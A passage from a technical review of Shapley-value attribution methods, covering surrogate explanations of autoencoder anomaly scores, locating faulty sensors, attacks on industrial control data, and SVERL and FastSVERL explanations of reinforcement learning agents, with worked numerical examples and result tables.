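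These judgements rest on the researchers' knowledge of the features, and no independent observations confirmed them. In the main numerical test, a random forest that used only 12 features, which the researchers selected with the help of the SHAP values, distinguished flagged from normal galaxies almost as well as one that used all 37. The scores were 0.956 and 0.962, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

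This shows that the 12 features carry most of the information about which galaxies the autoencoder flags. But the researchers had kept only features whose values differed significantly between flagged and normal galaxies, so a good result was likely. The SHAP values also explain the surrogate's predictions, and the test doesn't measure how closely those match the autoencoder's error. If the trees predict 0.6 for a galaxy whose real error is 1.0, the SHAP values explain the 0.6.

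Even a surrogate that predicts the error perfectly for every real galaxy can use different features from the autoencoder. If two features are nearly identical, the surrogate's trees may rely on one of them while the autoencoder responds to both, so the attributions would differ.

The gap can be wider when the surrogate receives less information than the autoencoder. *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025), a study of brain scans, trained a separate random forest for each of four diagnostic groups, including healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's disease. Each forest predicted a person's total reconstruction error from the brightness of whole brain regions, and the study used the forests' SHAP values to map the important regions for each group. A forest that receives one summary for each region can't respond to a small abnormal spot within it. Two groups' maps can also differ because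 their forests learned different rules from different people, even though the same autoencoder produced all the errors. A reader would need to know how accurately each forest predicts the error for people it wasn't trained on before interpreting these maps.

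## Does the attribution of an anomaly score find the faulty feature?

SHAP values show how a detector's anomaly score divides among its inputs, but an engineer who gets an alarm wants to know which sensor is broken. The values can describe the detector correctly and still assign the largest share of the score to a healthy sensor.

Sorting the features by reconstruction error doesn't reliably find the fault either. Takeishi (2019) points out in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* that a large error on one feature may come from abnormal behaviour in another. An autoencoder reconstructs each feature partly from the others, so one faulty reading can spoil several reconstructions.

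An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be larger for a healthy feature than for the faulty one. Suppose the normal readings of two sensors are always in the ratio 3 to 4, and an autoencoder returns the nearest point on that line. Both sensors should read 0, but the second reads 5. The nearest point to (0, 5) is (2.4, 3.2), so the reconstruction is off by 2.4 for the healthy sensor and 1.8 for the faulty one.

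Ordinary baselines cause a different problem. Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, scaled so that its average is 0, and an autoencoder reconstructs each reading as the average of all three. The temperature rises to 3, but the third sensor is stuck at 0. The autoencoder returns 2 for every sensor, so the squared errors are 1, 1 and 4, and the stuck sensor has the largest. But with a baseline of average values, the Shapley values of the total error are 3, 3 and 0, which attributes all of the error to the two healthy sensors.

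For an autoencoder like this one, a feature's Shapley value is the difference between its reading and the baseline, multiplied by the difference between its reading and its reconstruction. A sensor stuck at its average therefore gets zero, however wrong it is. Using many normal readings as baselines and averaging the results doesn't help, because it gives the same 3, 3 and 0 as long as those readings average 0. The calculation also creates new anomalies, as in Frye and colleagues' outlier test. For example, when only the first sensor is present, it scores the readings (3, 0, 0), which have the same error as the originals.

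### Exact conditional values for PCA

Takeishi's solution was to fill in the absent features with values that fit the present ones, as conditional Shapley values do. This is usually hard to compute, but there is an exact formula for principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few directions along which the data vary most and reconstructs each input from its position along them. It is in effect a linear autoencoder, with reconstruction x̂ = Bx for a fixed matrix B.

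The probabilistic version of PCA assumes that a few hidden factors and some random noise produce the data, all with normal distributions. If W contains the weights of the factors and σ² is the variance of the noise, the features have the covariance matrix C = WWᵀ + σ²I. Given the present features x_S, the absent ones then have a normal distribution with mean m and covariance V:

$$m = C_{\bar S S}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,x_S, \qquad V = C_{\bar S\bar S} - C_{\bar S S}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,C_{S\bar S}$$

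Here the data are centred on zero, and the subscripts pick out the rows and columns for the present features S and the absent features S̄. Takeishi defines v(S) as the expected reconstruction error divided by the number of features d, which works out as

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{d}\Big[e(x_S, m) + \operatorname{tr}\big((I-B)_{\bar S\bar S}\,V\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the error e when the best predictions replace the absent features. The second is the extra error expected because those predictions are uncertain. The value v(S) is exact, but Takeishi still estimated the Shapley values by sampling feature orderings.

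The main test used data on 387 cars with 11 features each, such as weight, engine size and fuel economy. Takeishi trained PCA on 300 cars, then took each of the other 87 and replaced one feature at a time with its highest value in the test set, for 957 trials. A second version used the lowest value. The table shows how often the altered feature ranked first or in the top three.

| Ranking | Highest value: first | Top three | Lowest value: first | Top three |
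|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction errors | 32% | 61% | 27% | 47% |
| Shapley values | 48% | 80% | 48% | 71% |
| Random order | 9% | 27% | 9% | 27% |

The Shapley values were clearly better than the raw errors, although they still put the wrong feature first in about half the trials. In one trial, Takeishi altered a car's weight, but the largest error was on its engine size. A perfect score wasn't possible, because a car that already had the highest value didn't change. The test didn't include Kernel SHAP, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using conditional values.

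Takeishi also applied the method to ten public datasets of real anomalies. Nobody knew which features had caused the anomalies, so he measured how closely the Shapley values followed the raw errors. Among the anomalies, the typical correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.99 across the datasets and exceeded 0.9 on four of them. On those four, an engineer would probably learn little more from the Shapley values than from the errors.

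### The lowest score within reach

A conditional distribution learned from normal data may be unreliable for an anomaly. In the temperature example, if only the stuck sensor is present, its reading of 0 leads the distribution to predict about 0 for the other two. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, raise this objection to Takeishi's earlier method, which works only for PCA. They also object to fixed baselines, such as those Antwarg and colleagues use with Kernel SHAP, because a good replacement value depends on both the input and the features that are absent.

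Their alternative is to give the absent features whatever nearby values make the input look most normal:

$$v(S) = \min_{y}\; e(y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_S = x_S,\;\; y \in M_x$$

Here e is the anomaly score and M_x is a neighbourhood of the input x. The features in S keep their actual values, so v(S) is high only if no nearby values of the other features give a low anomaly score. The method doesn't need a background set.

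In the temperature example, any single reading has a score of 0, because the other two can move to match it. The two healthy sensors together also have a score of 0. But if the stuck sensor and one healthy sensor are present, with readings of 0 and 3, the best value for the third is 1.5, which still leaves an error of 4.5. With no limit on the neighbourhood, the Shapley values are 1.25 for each healthy sensor and 3.5 for the stuck one. The method finds the fault because the two healthy sensors agree with each other. With only two sensors, both would get equal shares.

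The definition is too slow to use directly, so Takeishi and Kawahara simplify it in three steps:

1. Choosing a neighbourhood by hand is impractical, so they let the absent features move anywhere but add a penalty for moving far from the original values. The search minimises
$$e(y) + \frac{\gamma}{|\bar S|}\sum_{i\in\bar S}\operatorname{dist}(y_i, x_i)$$
and v(S) is the anomaly score at the result, without the penalty.
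2. This would still require a search for every subset. They run it only for the empty set and for each single feature, which takes d + 1 searches. For a larger S, they fill in each absent feature with the average of its values from the searches for the empty set and for the single features in S.
3. They estimate the Shapley values with Kernel SHAP's regression, using 2d + 2,048 sampled subsets.

The second step has no theoretical justification, but on a dataset with nine features it cut the time per anomaly from between 278 and 1,070 seconds to between 7 and 18, depending on the detector. Accuracy hardly changed on that dataset or on one with six features. With more features, the full set of searches took too long for a comparison. Varying the penalty weight γ from 0.001 to 10 made little difference.

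### Takeishi and Kawahara's tests

In the version they published in 2023, Takeishi and Kawahara tested the method on six datasets with 6 to 274 features. They altered one feature in each of a set of normal records, moving it by one to two standard deviations or, in the dataset of yes-or-no features, flipping it. They scored the altered feature's rank the way Antwarg and colleagues had scored their noise feature's, with 1 for first place, but here higher scores were better.

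Two of the four anomaly scores came from a variational autoencoder, whose encoder returns a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. These were its reconstruction error and a bound on the improbability of the input under the model. The third score was the improbability of the input under a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several normal distributions. The fourth came from DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with such a mixture.

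Over all 24 combinations of dataset and score, the new method had the highest median, 0.76. Kernel SHAP had a median of 0.72 with the eight most similar training records as its background, but 0.36 with eight cluster centres. Integrated gradients had a median of 0.69, and ACE, which fits a linear model around the anomaly, had 0.48. The new method was also the steadiest, with a 25th percentile of 0.67 compared with 0.47 for the next best method.

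The results for the autoencoder's reconstruction error look less favourable, because there the new method has a much simpler rival.

| Dataset | Features | Each feature's own error | Kernel SHAP, cluster centres | Kernel SHAP, similar records | Takeishi and Kawahara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| BreastW | 9 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| U2R | 10 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
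| Lympho | 59 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Musk | 166 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Arrhythmia | 274 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

For the autoencoder, sorting the features by reconstruction error identified the altered feature about as well as the new method did, averaging 0.81 over these datasets against 0.83. The new method had a much larger advantage with the Gaussian mixture. On the Musk data, it scored 0.97 with that model, while scoring each feature by how improbable it was on its own gave 0.08.

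Kernel SHAP's score of 0.08 on the Lympho data is what a random order of 59 features would get. Both versions of Kernel SHAP got this score with all four detectors, so the calculation may have failed on this dataset. Without Lympho, Kernel SHAP with similar records does about as well as the new method on the autoencoder's error. Kernel SHAP's poor results with cluster centres support the objection to fixed baselines.

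DAGMM's scores were the hardest to explain, and Takeishi and Kawahara suspect that strong interactions between features are the reason. The new method's results for DAGMM ranged from 0.71 on the U2R data to 0.17 on the Arrhythmia data.

They also tested real anomalies, for which they didn't know the faulty feature. They trained a classifier to distinguish normal records from anomalies, applied Kernel SHAP to it, and treated the feature with the highest attribution as the correct answer. They kept only anomalies for which that feature had at least twice the attribution of the next one. Three datasets had enough of these anomalies.

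The new method had a median score of 0.66. So did a simpler method that lets the search change every feature and ranks the features by how much they change. On the Musk data, the simpler method scored about 0.64 with every detector, and the new one never exceeded 0.14. This test is hard to interpret, because a classifier can separate two groups of records by a feature that doesn't make a particular record unusual.

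Takeishi and Kawahara say that locating faults rigorously requires a physical or causal model of the system, and they don't claim that their method is rigorous in this sense. They recommend using several attribution methods together.

### When a healthy sensor gets the blame

A ranking always puts some feature first. An engineer may instead want to decide separately for each sensor whether it is faulty, by checking whether its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, ask whether this works better than applying a threshold to the sensor's own anomaly score. They define v(S) as

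$$v(S) = -\ln f_S(x_S)$$

where f_S is the probability density of the sensors in S under normal conditions. The more unusual the readings, the higher the score.

If the sensors are independent, their joint density is the product of their separate densities, so v(S) is the sum of the scores of the individual sensors in S. Adding sensor i to any group then raises v by v({i}), so its Shapley value is exactly v({i}). The two tests are therefore identical, and calculating the Shapley values has no benefit. Blum and colleagues confirmed this with 20 million simulated readings for each of 12 settings. In one setting, where an attack added 10 to the reading of a sensor with a standard deviation of 2, both tests had an error rate of 0.87%.

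With correlated sensors, the Shapley value can be much worse. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only the second, adding a constant of up to 20 to its readings. As the constant grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the first sensor approached one. The test based on the first sensor's own score was unaffected, because that score doesn't depend on the second sensor.

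They showed this only by simulation, but a small calculation explains it. Take two sensors whose normal readings have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation ρ of 0.9. The second sensor is faulty, and the readings are (0, 4). Leaving out the constants in the density, a single reading x has a score of x²/2, and both readings together have a score of

$$v(\{1,2\}) = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

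| Sensors in S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| healthy sensor | 0 |
| faulty sensor | 8 |
| both | 42.1 |

The healthy sensor adds nothing if it comes first and 34.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is about 17.1. The faulty sensor adds 8 if it comes first and 42.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is about 25.1. Most of the total score comes from the disagreement between the sensors, and the Shapley value splits that part equally between them.

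Under normal conditions, a sensor's Shapley value averages 0.5, so 17.1 would exceed any sensible threshold, even though the healthy sensor's own score is 0. If the faulty sensor reads a instead of 4, the healthy sensor's Shapley value is ρ²a²/(4(1 − ρ²)). If the correlation isn't zero, a large enough fault will push the healthy sensor over any fixed threshold.

The ranking is still correct, since 25.1 is more than 17.1. With two sensors, the difference between the Shapley values always equals the difference between the separate scores, which is 8 here. An engineer who inspects only the top sensor would pick the same one with either method.

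But the separate scores can't reveal a reading that is unusual only in combination with others. Suppose both sensors should read about 2, but the second is stuck at 0. Their separate scores are 2 and 0, and their Shapley values are 6.3 and 4.3, so both methods rank the healthy sensor first.

Takeishi and Kawahara's function has the same problem. If the anomaly score is the joint score above and there is no limit on the neighbourhood, the lowest score reachable with one reading fixed at x is x²/2. This gives the same game, so the healthy sensor again gets 17.1.

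Fang and Blum (2026) show in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* that sharing the disagreement can also help. They assume that the attack's size is known and that only the first sensor can be attacked. They define v(S) as the logarithm of how many times more probable the readings in S are with the attack than without it. For independent sensors, the Shapley test is again identical to the separate test. For two sensors with a correlation close to 1, they prove that the Shapley test makes fewer errors, because the second sensor is known to be healthy and its reading indicates what the first should read.

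By their formulas, with a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley value separates attacked readings from normal ones 2.2 times as widely as the first sensor's own score does, relative to the noise. The joint score of both sensors does slightly better, at 2.3 times, and is simpler to compute.

Fang and Blum also state that the Shapley test does worse when the correlation is close to −1. This can't be right, because reversing the sign of the second sensor's readings turns a correlation of −0.99 into 0.99 without changing the first sensor's Shapley value. The test must therefore do equally well in both cases.

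### Does this apply to autoencoders?

The result for independent sensors mostly doesn't apply to autoencoders. It holds whenever v(S) is a sum of separate scores, one per feature. An autoencoder's total error is such a sum only if the model reconstructs each feature from that feature alone, but people use autoencoders because these models learn how features are related.

The result for correlated sensors partly carries over, depending on how the user fills in absent features. The two-sensor autoencoder from the previous section reconstructs both readings as their average, so its total squared error for the readings (0, 4) is 8. The attributions below leave out Takeishi's division by the number of features.

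| How absent features are filled in | Healthy sensor | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of average values | 0 | 8 |
| Conditional distribution (Takeishi) | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Lowest reachable score (Takeishi and Kawahara) | 4 | 4 |

With the last two methods, the healthy sensor gets about half the attribution, and the amount it gets grows with the square of the fault. The average baseline attributes the whole score to the faulty sensor, but only because the healthy sensor happens to read its average. At other operating levels, the same fault gets different attributions. If both sensors should read −2 and the faulty one again reads 4 too high, the readings are (−2, 2) and each sensor gets 4. A larger fault would increase the healthy sensor's attribution, so it too would eventually cross any fixed threshold. If both should read 2, the readings are (2, 6), and the healthy sensor gets −4 and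 the faulty one 12.

These examples are linear and have only two sensors. With more sensors, the healthy ones can outweigh the faulty one, as in the temperature example, unless the fault spreads to them. Faults often spread in industrial plants because controllers react to false readings. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested several attribution methods under these conditions. They used 67 manipulations of sensors and actuators (such as valves and pumps) in two real water systems in Singapore, and 89 in a simulated chemical plant. Their neural networks are forecasters, like Noorchenarboo and Grolinger's, and predict a plant's next state from its previous 50.

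At the moment of detection, the manipulated feature had the largest error in only 24% to 39% of the detected attacks, depending on the network. In about a third of them, it wasn't among the ten largest errors. SHAP, which was used to explain the prediction with the largest error, did worse. On average, it ranked the manipulated feature 19% to 22% of the way down the list, compared with 14% to 19% for the raw errors.

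Timing was a large part of the problem. In one attack on a water treatment plant, a sensor's false readings weren't enough to raise an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had responded. Other alarms came so early that the networks' input contained little of the attack.

SHAP did better when detection came 50 to 99 steps after the attack started and Fung and colleagues explained the network's input from the right moment. With one network, SHAP placed the manipulated feature 11% of the way down the ranking, compared with 23% for the raw errors. With another, there was no difference. Each network detected only 9 to 12 attacks in this period, and an operator wouldn't know when an attack had started. Combining several methods worked better than any single method.

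## What can be attributed in a reinforcement learning agent?

Unlike a classifier's output, an agent's action changes the state it faces next and the rewards it collects. Shapley values can therefore be used to explain the action the agent takes, the reward it predicts or the reward it obtains. Each of these quantities has its own characteristic function, and a feature with a large attribution for one may have an attribution of zero, or of the opposite sign, for another.

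In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek analysed the choice of what to attribute and called their approach SVERL. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), they developed it into a framework with three targets, which they call behaviour, predictions and outcomes.

### Three characteristic functions

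Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. Its return G is the sum of its future rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. S is again a set of known features, and s_S denotes their values in the state being explained. All three functions use p^π(s′ | s_S), how often the agent is in state s′ when the known features have these values.

For behaviour, the payoff is the average probability of the action over the states that match the known features:

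$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(S)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_S)\,\pi(a\mid s')$$

If the action is a continuous quantity, such as the torque on a joint, the average action takes the place of the probability.

For predictions, the payoff is the average of the value function V̂, the estimate of future reward, over the same states:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(S)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_S)\,\hat V(s')$$

For outcomes, the payoff is the return the agent would obtain if it had to act in state s using only the known features:

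$$v_{\text{outcome}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_S}\left[G\mid s\right]$$

Here μ_S is the policy that chooses each action in state s with the averaged probability from the behaviour formula and follows π in every other state.

Explaining a prediction involves hiding a feature from an observer, which changes what the observer expects while the agent still sees everything. When the outcome is being explained instead, the feature is hidden from the agent itself, which changes what the agent does.

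### One gridworld, three explanations

In an example from the 2025 paper, an agent moves on a grid two columns wide and four rows high. It starts in one of the two bottom corners, and both squares in the top row are goals. Each move subtracts 1 from the return, and reaching a goal adds 10. The state has two features, the column x and the row y. The square directly above the bottom left corner is missing. From that corner, the best policy goes east and then north three times, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6. From every other square, it goes north.

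The agent visits the bottom left corner in half of its episodes and the three squares below the right-hand goal in all of them. It therefore makes 1/7 of its decisions in the corner and 2/7 in each of the other three squares.

Suppose we want to explain the agent's return from the bottom left corner, where x = 1 and y = 1. Given neither feature, the agent goes east with probability 1/7 and north with probability 6/7. Going north there leaves it in place and reduces its return by 1. It takes seven tries on average to go east, so the six wasted moves reduce its return from 6 to 0. Given only y = 1, it could be in either bottom corner, and the bottom right is twice as likely. It then goes east with probability 1/3 and gets an average return of 4. Given only x = 1, it must be in the bottom left corner, because it never visits the rest of that column, so it goes east immediately and gets a return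 of 6.

| Features known | Probability of going east | Return obtained | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| x | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| x and y | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley value of x** | +0.76 | +4 | −1.19 |
| **Shapley value of y** | +0.10 | +2 | −0.52 |

Beechey and colleagues give the figures for the return obtained, and the other two columns follow from their definitions. Both features have positive values for the outcome, because the agent does better when it knows its position, but negative values for the prediction, because the corner is the worst place to be. Reading the last column as a measure of what helps the agent would therefore give the wrong sign for both features.

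### What attributing a value function leaves out

The 2023 paper argues that Shapley values of a value function explain the function's predictions, not the agent's behaviour or performance. The explanation assumes that the agent will still see every feature when it acts.

A simpler gridworld with two columns, three rows, no missing squares and the same rewards shows the problem. The best action is always north, which returns 8 from the bottom row (y = 1) and 9 from the middle row. The agent spends equal time in the four squares below the goals, so the predicted return without knowing x or y is 8.5. Learning that y = 1 lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not x is known, so y gets a Shapley value of −0.5 for the prediction. But the agent would go north without knowing y and still get 8, so the Shapley value of y for the outcome is zero.

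A feature can also affect the outcome but get zero attribution for the value prediction. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its value function predicts zero in every position. All nine squares therefore get zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The outcome attributions give the most credit to the opponent's two squares, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

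Attributing the policy avoids this but doesn't show whether the decision mattered. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle at a junction where left and right are equally good routes. If it turns left whenever it sees a road sign and right otherwise, the sign explains the turn but doesn't affect the journey time.

Attributions for a single action don't show how a feature affects the other actions. In one square of another gridworld, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best action, but the two contribute equally to the return because x also makes the worst action more likely.

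The argument shows that value attributions can fail to match behaviour, but sometimes they do match. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, the player can re-roll either die, both or neither, and may win if the total is at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. In every state, a die has a negative prediction attribution exactly when this policy re-rolls it. A person can find such a match only by comparing the attributions with the policy, as Beechey and colleagues did.

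### Hiding a feature once or throughout

The outcome function above hides features only in the state being explained. The 2023 paper calls this a local explanation. It also defines a global explanation, which hides the features in every state, so the agent follows the averaged policy for the whole episode.

The two values can disagree. In the bottom right corner of the four-row gridworld, the local value of y is −0.17. An agent that knows only that y = 1 could still be in the left corner, so it wastes more moves going east than it would if it knew nothing. If we hide the features throughout the episode, the value of y is exactly zero. Knowing the row still adds a third of a move at the start, but it saves a third of a move higher up, where the row is enough for the agent to choose north.

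Local values suit questions about one decision, while global values suit questions such as whether a vehicle could manage without a certain sensor. Beechey and colleagues also average the global values over the states the agent visits and find x slightly more than twice as important as y.

Because an agent may return to the same state, the local version also requires choosing whether to hide the features on every visit or only on the first. The definition hides them on every visit, so in the bottom left corner the agent can bump into the gap repeatedly without learning from it. As a result, x gets 4 and y gets 2. If we hid the features only on the first visit, a mistake would waste at most one move, and x would get 0.76 and y 0.10. The ratio between them would rise from 2 to about 8. Neither version is wrong, but a reader who sees only that x is twice as important as y wouldn't guess that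 the ratio depends on hiding the features on every visit.

### What the 2025 framework revises

The 2023 paper treats value-function attributions mainly as a mistake. The 2025 paper accepts them as explanations of predictions, as long as people don't read them as explanations of behaviour or outcomes. In one of its examples, an agent must guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves two possible codes. This clue gets positive attributions for the next guess and for the outcome, because it narrows the search. Its attribution for the prediction is large and negative, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code.

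The framework also classifies earlier uses of SHAP on agents. Applying SHAP to a value function gives the marginal version of a prediction explanation, and applying it to action probabilities gives the marginal version of a behaviour explanation. Applying it to the number that encodes a discrete action doesn't have a clear meaning. For example, if 0 stands for left, 1 for straight on and 2 for right, averaging left and right gives straight on. Explaining the probability of each action separately avoids this problem.

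The 2025 paper also corrects an error. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained an agent that drives a taxi around a grid, and reported that in one state its y coordinate mattered much more to performance than its x coordinate. They reasoned that a taxi that knew only x might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place, which carries a large penalty. But they had accidentally swapped the two values, and x contributed more. The mistake shows how easily people can find a plausible explanation for a wrong value. According to the later paper, they misread the result because they looked at only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages.

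One way to check an explanation of an attribution is to compute attributions for another target. In a small version of Minesweeper, some unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome attributions. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it, so they computed the behaviour attributions, which showed that it did.

Averaging attributions over many states to summarise an agent doesn't always work. For behaviour and predictions, the average over the states the agent visits is zero for every feature. In the three-row gridworld, for example, y gets −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the middle row. Averaging the absolute values avoids this cancellation but loses the signs.

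### Why use conditional values?

All three functions use conditional values. Beechey and colleagues also considered retraining the agent on each subset of features, but that would explain the new agents rather than the original, and the new agents might not learn a stable policy. They considered replacing hidden features with a special marker too, but an agent trained without the marker would not necessarily treat it as missing information.

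Marginal values avoid both problems but can create impossible states. To explain the bottom left corner with only x known, the marginal version keeps x = 1 and draws y from all the agent's visits. This gives the missing square in 2/7 of the draws, and in another 2/7 it gives a square that exists but that the agent never visits, so its policy there may be arbitrary. The conditional version uses only states the agent visits. It also gives the policy closest to the original, by average squared difference in action probabilities, among all policies that use only the known features.

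As in supervised learning, the conditional version of Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the agent ignores. Suppose a vehicle passes two road signs, one pointing right with a distance of 10 miles and one pointing left with a distance of 2 miles, and always follows the arrow. For the right turn at the first sign, the marginal version gives 0.5 to the arrow and nothing to the distance, while the conditional version gives 0.25 to each.

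Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use every feature to some extent, so a truly ignored feature is rare. This only partly answers the objection, because if a network hardly used the distance, the distance would have a marginal value near zero but a conditional value still near 0.25. Their stronger replies are that the framework also works with marginal values, and that knowledge of which features cause others could be used to direct the credit to the cause. Mehyeddine, Natalino Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Performance*, modified SVERL to account for links between features, then used it to explain why an agent managing an optical network rejects some connection requests in advance.

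Conditional values also make the explanation depend on where the agent goes. In the four-row gridworld, x = 1 identifies the bottom left corner only because the agent never visits the rest of that column. If some episodes started higher up in the column, x = 1 would no longer identify the corner, and x would get less credit even if the policy in the corner hadn't changed.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing power, because every subset of features needs its own average over the state space. The Minesweeper game has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so a single explanation can involve around 11 billion terms. Beechey and colleagues describe this as close to the limit of exact calculation.

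### FastSVERL

FastSVERL replaces these sums with neural networks. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train up to three of them.

1. A characteristic network estimates the behaviour or prediction payoffs. It receives a state with some features replaced by a value that never occurs in the data, and tries to predict the output of the full policy or value function.
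2. For outcomes, a further network estimates the return of the modified policy. It takes the state to explain and the set of known features as extra inputs, so one network covers every combination. Otherwise, each combination would be a separate reinforcement learning problem.
3. A Shapley network takes a state and returns an attribution for each feature. It learns from the estimated payoffs in the same way as FastSHAP's explainer.

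For behaviour, the characteristic network π̂ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\hat\pi(s,a\mid S)\big)^2\right]$$

over visited states, actions and random subsets S. It can't get this to zero, because states that look the same with some features hidden can have different action probabilities. In the gridworld, a network that sees only y = 1 gets a target of 1 for going east a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The guess with the smallest squared error is 1/3, which is the conditional payoff.

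#### Old data and a changing agent

The networks should learn from states that the current agent visits. If collecting new data is impractical, Beechey and Şimşek reuse data from earlier in training, when the agent followed a different policy. They weight each recorded step by the probability that the current policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy would have chosen it.

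In a small code-guessing game, these weights reduced the error of the characteristic network, but new data reduced it more. In the four-row gridworld, the raw weights did worse than no weights, and rescaling them within each batch gave the best results with old data.

It isn't clear why the weights helped. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the current one chooses them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and each occurs half the time, so they average 1. The same is true in any state where the old policy could choose every action. On average, the weights therefore don't change how much each state counts, although they are meant to correct for differences in how often the two policies visit it.

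FastSVERL can also learn alongside an agent that is still training. When the explanation networks were updated only once or twice per agent update, their errors rose sharply when the agent suddenly improved, but with 10 or 50 updates the errors stayed fairly low. This lets people watch how an agent's explanations change during training, but most of the updates then train the explanation networks rather than the agent.

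#### Accuracy and cost

The main accuracy test used a code-guessing game with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour payoffs, the outcome payoffs and the outcome attributions. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which matters in this game because the eight features share differences in a return that ranges only from −2 to 1. Errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. Errors were also low for behaviour and predictions in a game with 15 features and more than 100,000 states.

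For larger games, Beechey and Şimşek could test only whether training stabilised. The table shows the average number of updates this took for behaviour explanations.

| Features | States, at least | Characteristic network | Shapley network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

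The number of updates hardly changed while the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold. In a separate test on simple grids of up to several dimensions, the number of updates grew with the number of states, but not much with the number of features. The results probably differ because a trained agent visits only a tiny part of a large game. The researchers didn't record computing times, so these counts are the only measure of how much computation the method needs.

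Convergence doesn't show that a Shapley network's attributions are right. The size of the loss doesn't measure their accuracy either, because even perfect Shapley values leave some loss when features interact, as with Kernel SHAP. Beechey and Şimşek, by contrast, suggest that a network whose loss approaches zero has learned to explain the estimated payoffs.

The one explanation shown from the largest game assigns most of the credit to recent guesses, which fits a sensible strategy, and none to the unused row for the sixth guess. Assigning that row no credit is an easy test, because the row is always empty when the agent has to choose and so carries no information.

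A variant of FastSVERL drops the characteristic network. To get each payoff during training, it picks one recorded state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. These single-state payoffs are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the smallest code-guessing game, the variant halved the total training for behaviour explanations and was as accurate as using exact payoffs. It saved little training for outcome explanations, because most of that training goes into estimating returns.

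Continuous states remain a problem because few recorded states match exactly when variables such as speed and position can take any value. Beechey and Şimşek suggest training another model to estimate which states are likely, but they tested FastSVERL only on games and grids with discrete states. They haven't proved that the outcome network converges or tested whether the explanations help people.

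### Features of the environment, and time

*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining agents' behaviour, objects that outcome attributions measure only how useful a feature is as information for the agent's decisions. A feature can affect what happens in the environment and still get an attribution of zero. In the three-row gridworld, y determines how far away the goal is, but its outcome attribution is zero because the agent goes north anyway. Ice on a road may slow every journey, but its outcome attribution is also zero if the agent would drive the same way without seeing it. Prediction attributions can pick up such effects, which is a good reason to report them alongside outcome attributions. *BXRL* proposes replacing the return with any measure of behaviour the user cares about, but the attributions would still show only how much observing each feature contributes to that measure.

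SVERL's outcome attributions also combine all the rewards that follow a state into one number, so they give little information about timing. If a feature gets +4, the reader can't tell whether it saved the agent from an immediate mistake or from one 20 steps later. The attributions also don't credit the earlier actions that brought the agent to this state. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes between methods that explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. SVERL's local explanations start from a single state, so they don't explain a sequence.

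Some Shapley methods divide credit over time for other kinds of model. TimeSHAP can attribute a recurrent classifier's output to individual time steps, and *TempShap* (2026) attributes a forecaster's error to each feature at each time. Doing the same for an agent's return would be harder, because hiding information from the agent at one step can change every state that follows. Beechey and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by restoring the agent's full view in every other state. This isolates the effect of one state but can't show how information from several steps works together.

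## What have SHAP studies of deep reinforcement learning agents found?

Most applied studies explain what an agent's network outputs in one state at a time, and leave aside the return the agent goes on to collect. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained agent for one or more episodes and record the states it visits. Some researchers generate random states instead.
2. Choose a baseline or a background set, often from the same recordings.
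3. Pick an output to explain. This can be an action's probability, a continuous command such as a speed, or a Q-value, which is the agent's estimate of the return from taking a particular action.
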